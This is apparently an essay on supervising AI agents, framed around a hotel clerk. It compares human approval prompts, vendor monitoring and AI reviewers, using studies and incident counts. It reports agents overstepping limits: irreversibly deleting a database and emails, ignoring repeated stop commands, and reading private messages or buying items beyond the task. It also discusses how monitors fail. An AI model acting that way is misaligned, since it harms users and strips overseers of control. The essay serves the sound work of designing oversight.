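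Many agents stop before certain actions and ask the user to approve them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably safe, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, and the company therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

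In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read an agent's permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make them go away. The requests are also part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

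The fullest account of what experts do comes from Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, who interviewed 17 experienced developers in 2025. The developers put real effort into supervision before the agent started, by setting limits, agreeing on a plan and cutting the job into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent at work. When they reviewed its results, they relied on four shortcuts:

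| Developers' shortcut | What a clerk might do |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Read "I will refund the deposit" as proof of a refund |
| Treat passed tests as proof that the program is correct | Trust a green "Completed" |
| Skim the output and explanations for anything odd | Glance down the list of messages |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | Accept its account of a foreign card's rules |

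Some developers also gave the same request to two agents and were reassured when the agents agreed, although models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because the agents produce more output than anyone can read. They expect people with less experience to have more trouble. That is plausible but untested, and their sample was narrow, since 12 of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers.

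The clerk's prospects may be better than findings about programmers suggest. A programmer may face hundreds of requests a day about commands that are hard to interpret, while the clerk has about four refunds a night to check. The best evidence on people like the clerk comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

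Participants who had to approve every action let through 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the others. Excluding one arguable case, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, the 40% falls to 32%. They were plainly reading the requests. But their session lasted about eleven minutes and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas the hotel's agent gets about one request in fifty wrong and the clerk will supervise it for months.

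Yan also let some participants set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. This arrangement blocked the fewest such actions, yet participants reported a high degree of control under it, as they did under all the others. An operator's feeling of being in control is therefore poor evidence that the supervision works. Dissanayake and colleagues found that confidence was also a poor guide. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they left a silent defect in place.

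A visible failure doesn't keep people alert for long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct result came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a hotel can't rely on last month's missing refund to keep its clerk careful.

How closely people pay attention seems to depend on what they are asked to look at and how often. The same users who refuse 3% of permission requests from Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A plan arrives rarely and gives information about the whole job. Some evidence also suggests that experienced users change how they supervise instead of giving up. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent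 more often. These interruptions don't prove that they catch serious errors, which users find harder to notice.

For the hotel, this means replacing approval pop-ups with a ledger check at fixed times, which doesn't depend on the clerk suspecting a problem. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors to see whether the overseer finds them. If the manager planted one false refund message a week, a clerk who catches half of such errors would have a one-in-sixteen chance of finding all four in a month, so the manager would soon know whether the clerk was still checking.

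### Time to act

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* sorts 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident can count under several. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved agents working largely on their own. In 42, someone tried to stop the agent or hand the work to a person but failed to regain control. The counts cover only incidents that reached the press or public databases, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

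A coding agent deleted the main database of a company called PocketOS and its backups in about nine seconds. An agent built on OpenClaw began deleting a Meta alignment director's email and continued despite her repeated commands to stop. She had to get to her computer to end the program, and by then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages. At an Australian telecoms company, a bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. The website-building agent Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in, and more than 170 applications were released with the flaw.

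These cases are a strong objection to relying on anyone's reactions, but not to relying on untrained people in particular. An expert in AI alignment couldn't use her phone to stop her own agent. The outcome depended on how the owner or developer had set up the agent: what it could delete, whether it had to wait, and whether the stop control was outside the conversation. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of supervision methods that is consistent with this. The choice of method affected how often users encountered harmful actions more than it affected their ability to correct them. Holding refunds until 7 a.m., for example, would give the clerk hours to find a wrong one.

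So the vendor can largely make the fourth premise hold, and the first two hold for work with clear terms and a system of record. Sustained attention is the weak point, and both rival proposals start from that problem.

### A central team watching many sites

Makers of jet engines don't expect pilots to notice a bearing that is slowly wearing out. Sensors measure the engine's temperatures, pressures, shaft speeds and vibration, and the aircraft sends the readings to the ground. Specialists compare these readings with a model of a healthy engine and with other engines of the same type, then advise the airline to inspect or replace a part. Similarly, a lift's controller reports faults and door movements to the maker's service centre, which can send a technician before the building's manager calls.

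The case for monitoring agents centrally is mainly statistical. Suppose an update makes the agent mishandle one refund in fifty. A hotel with four refunds a night would see the fault about once in twelve nights and might dismiss it as a fluke. A vendor watching 200 such hotels would see about 16 cases on the first night. The central team would also have trained people whose main job is watching, and Parasuraman and colleagues' volunteers did well under that condition.

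Published results for engines and lifts come mostly from companies that sell the service. Thyssenkrupp launched its lift-monitoring system MAX in 2015 with a target of halving the time lifts spend out of order. Better evidence comes from hospitals where specialists remotely monitor intensive-care patients in several units. In 2011 Craig Lilly and colleagues reported that the share of patients who died in hospital fell from 13.6% to 11.8% after seven units adopted such a system and changed how they worked. In 2009 Eric Thomas and colleagues had found no overall improvement in survival across six units, where local doctors gave the remote team full authority to treat only about 31% of patients. For the rest, the team could step in only when a patient's life was in danger.

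An agent vendor would face the same question of authority. If its support desk notices a false refund message at 2 a.m. but is not allowed to pause the agent or pay the guest, someone at the hotel still has to act. The comparison with engines is also limited, because the same physics applies to an engine on every aircraft, while a €140 refund can be right at one hotel and wrong at the next.

### A second AI as the inspector

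A second AI could read every action and report to the clerk in plain words. Advocates can cite Anthropic's experiment, in which an automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers. The classifier's performance didn't decline over a session. Testers also added little as a second check, refusing only six of the 116 commands the classifier let through. In August 2026 Anthropic began making this check, instead of permission requests, the default in its coding agent for most subscribers.

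Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing at stake. Dangerous commands are also easier to recognise than most of the hotel's errors. A €140 refund to the wrong guest looks like a correct one unless the inspector checks the booking. AI judges also do much worse when they can't see the outcome. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

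In one group of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed each of the agent's actions and either allowed it or referred it to an untrained participant. The model referred all seven out-of-bounds actions, along with three of the 11 actions the user needed. Participants blocked only 54% of the out-of-bounds actions and approved the rest. If the model had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also the three the user needed.

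A prompt like "The agent wants to refund €140. Allow?" doesn't give even a good inspector at the hotel enough information to judge the refund. The report should give the reason for the doubt, and the harness should refuse anything the hotel never permits. Users may not be able to choose this arrangement. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that in commercial agents, the only alternative to constant requests is often an AI reviewer that users can barely control, if at all.

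### Where the three positions part

| | Night clerk | Vendor's central team | Second AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Guests' details stay in systems the hotel already uses | Vendor's staff may read guests' messages | Another system processes guests' details |
| Cost | Minutes a night, plus training | Staff around the clock, shared among many hotels | A charge for each check |
| Connection | Can phone the payment company if the network fails | Loses sight of the hotel if its records stop arriving | The same, unless it runs at the hotel |
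| Conflict of interest | The hotel keeps the money if a promised refund goes unpaid | The vendor assesses its own product | The same, if the vendor supplies it |
| Local knowledge | The guest, the building and the house rules | Faults that recur across hotels | Whatever is in the records |

Privacy and cost are matters of degree. A vendor can send its central team only amounts, references and errors, and four ledger checks a night take the hotel's clerk about two hours a month. Losing the connection matters less than it does for an aircraft, because an agent that can't reach the network can't issue refunds either. It matters most when the connection fails partway through a refund.

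Conflict of interest is harder to remove. A vendor that finds a fault in its agent may have to refund some customers and explain the fault to the others. Engine makers have partly solved this through their contracts. Many airlines pay by the hour flown, so the maker loses money when an engine is out of use. In the same way, a hotel could pay its vendor only for requests confirmed in the ledger or booking system. Mitchell and colleagues advise separating the overseer from anyone who benefits from approval. This applies to the hotel too, which is a reason to let guests see the status of their own refunds.

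How much of the inspection can be done remotely depends on how much local knowledge it requires. A central team or a second AI can find a refund that appears twice in the ledger. Unless somebody wrote it down, though, neither can tell that the guest in room 12 has already had her deposit back in cash, or that the owner promised a wedding party free cancellation over the telephone. A vendor could measure how much this matters by taking a few hundred confirmed failures and counting how many were detectable from the records alone. If nearly all were, the clerk's job could shrink to acting on other people's findings, but if only half were, remote inspection could not replace the person at the desk.
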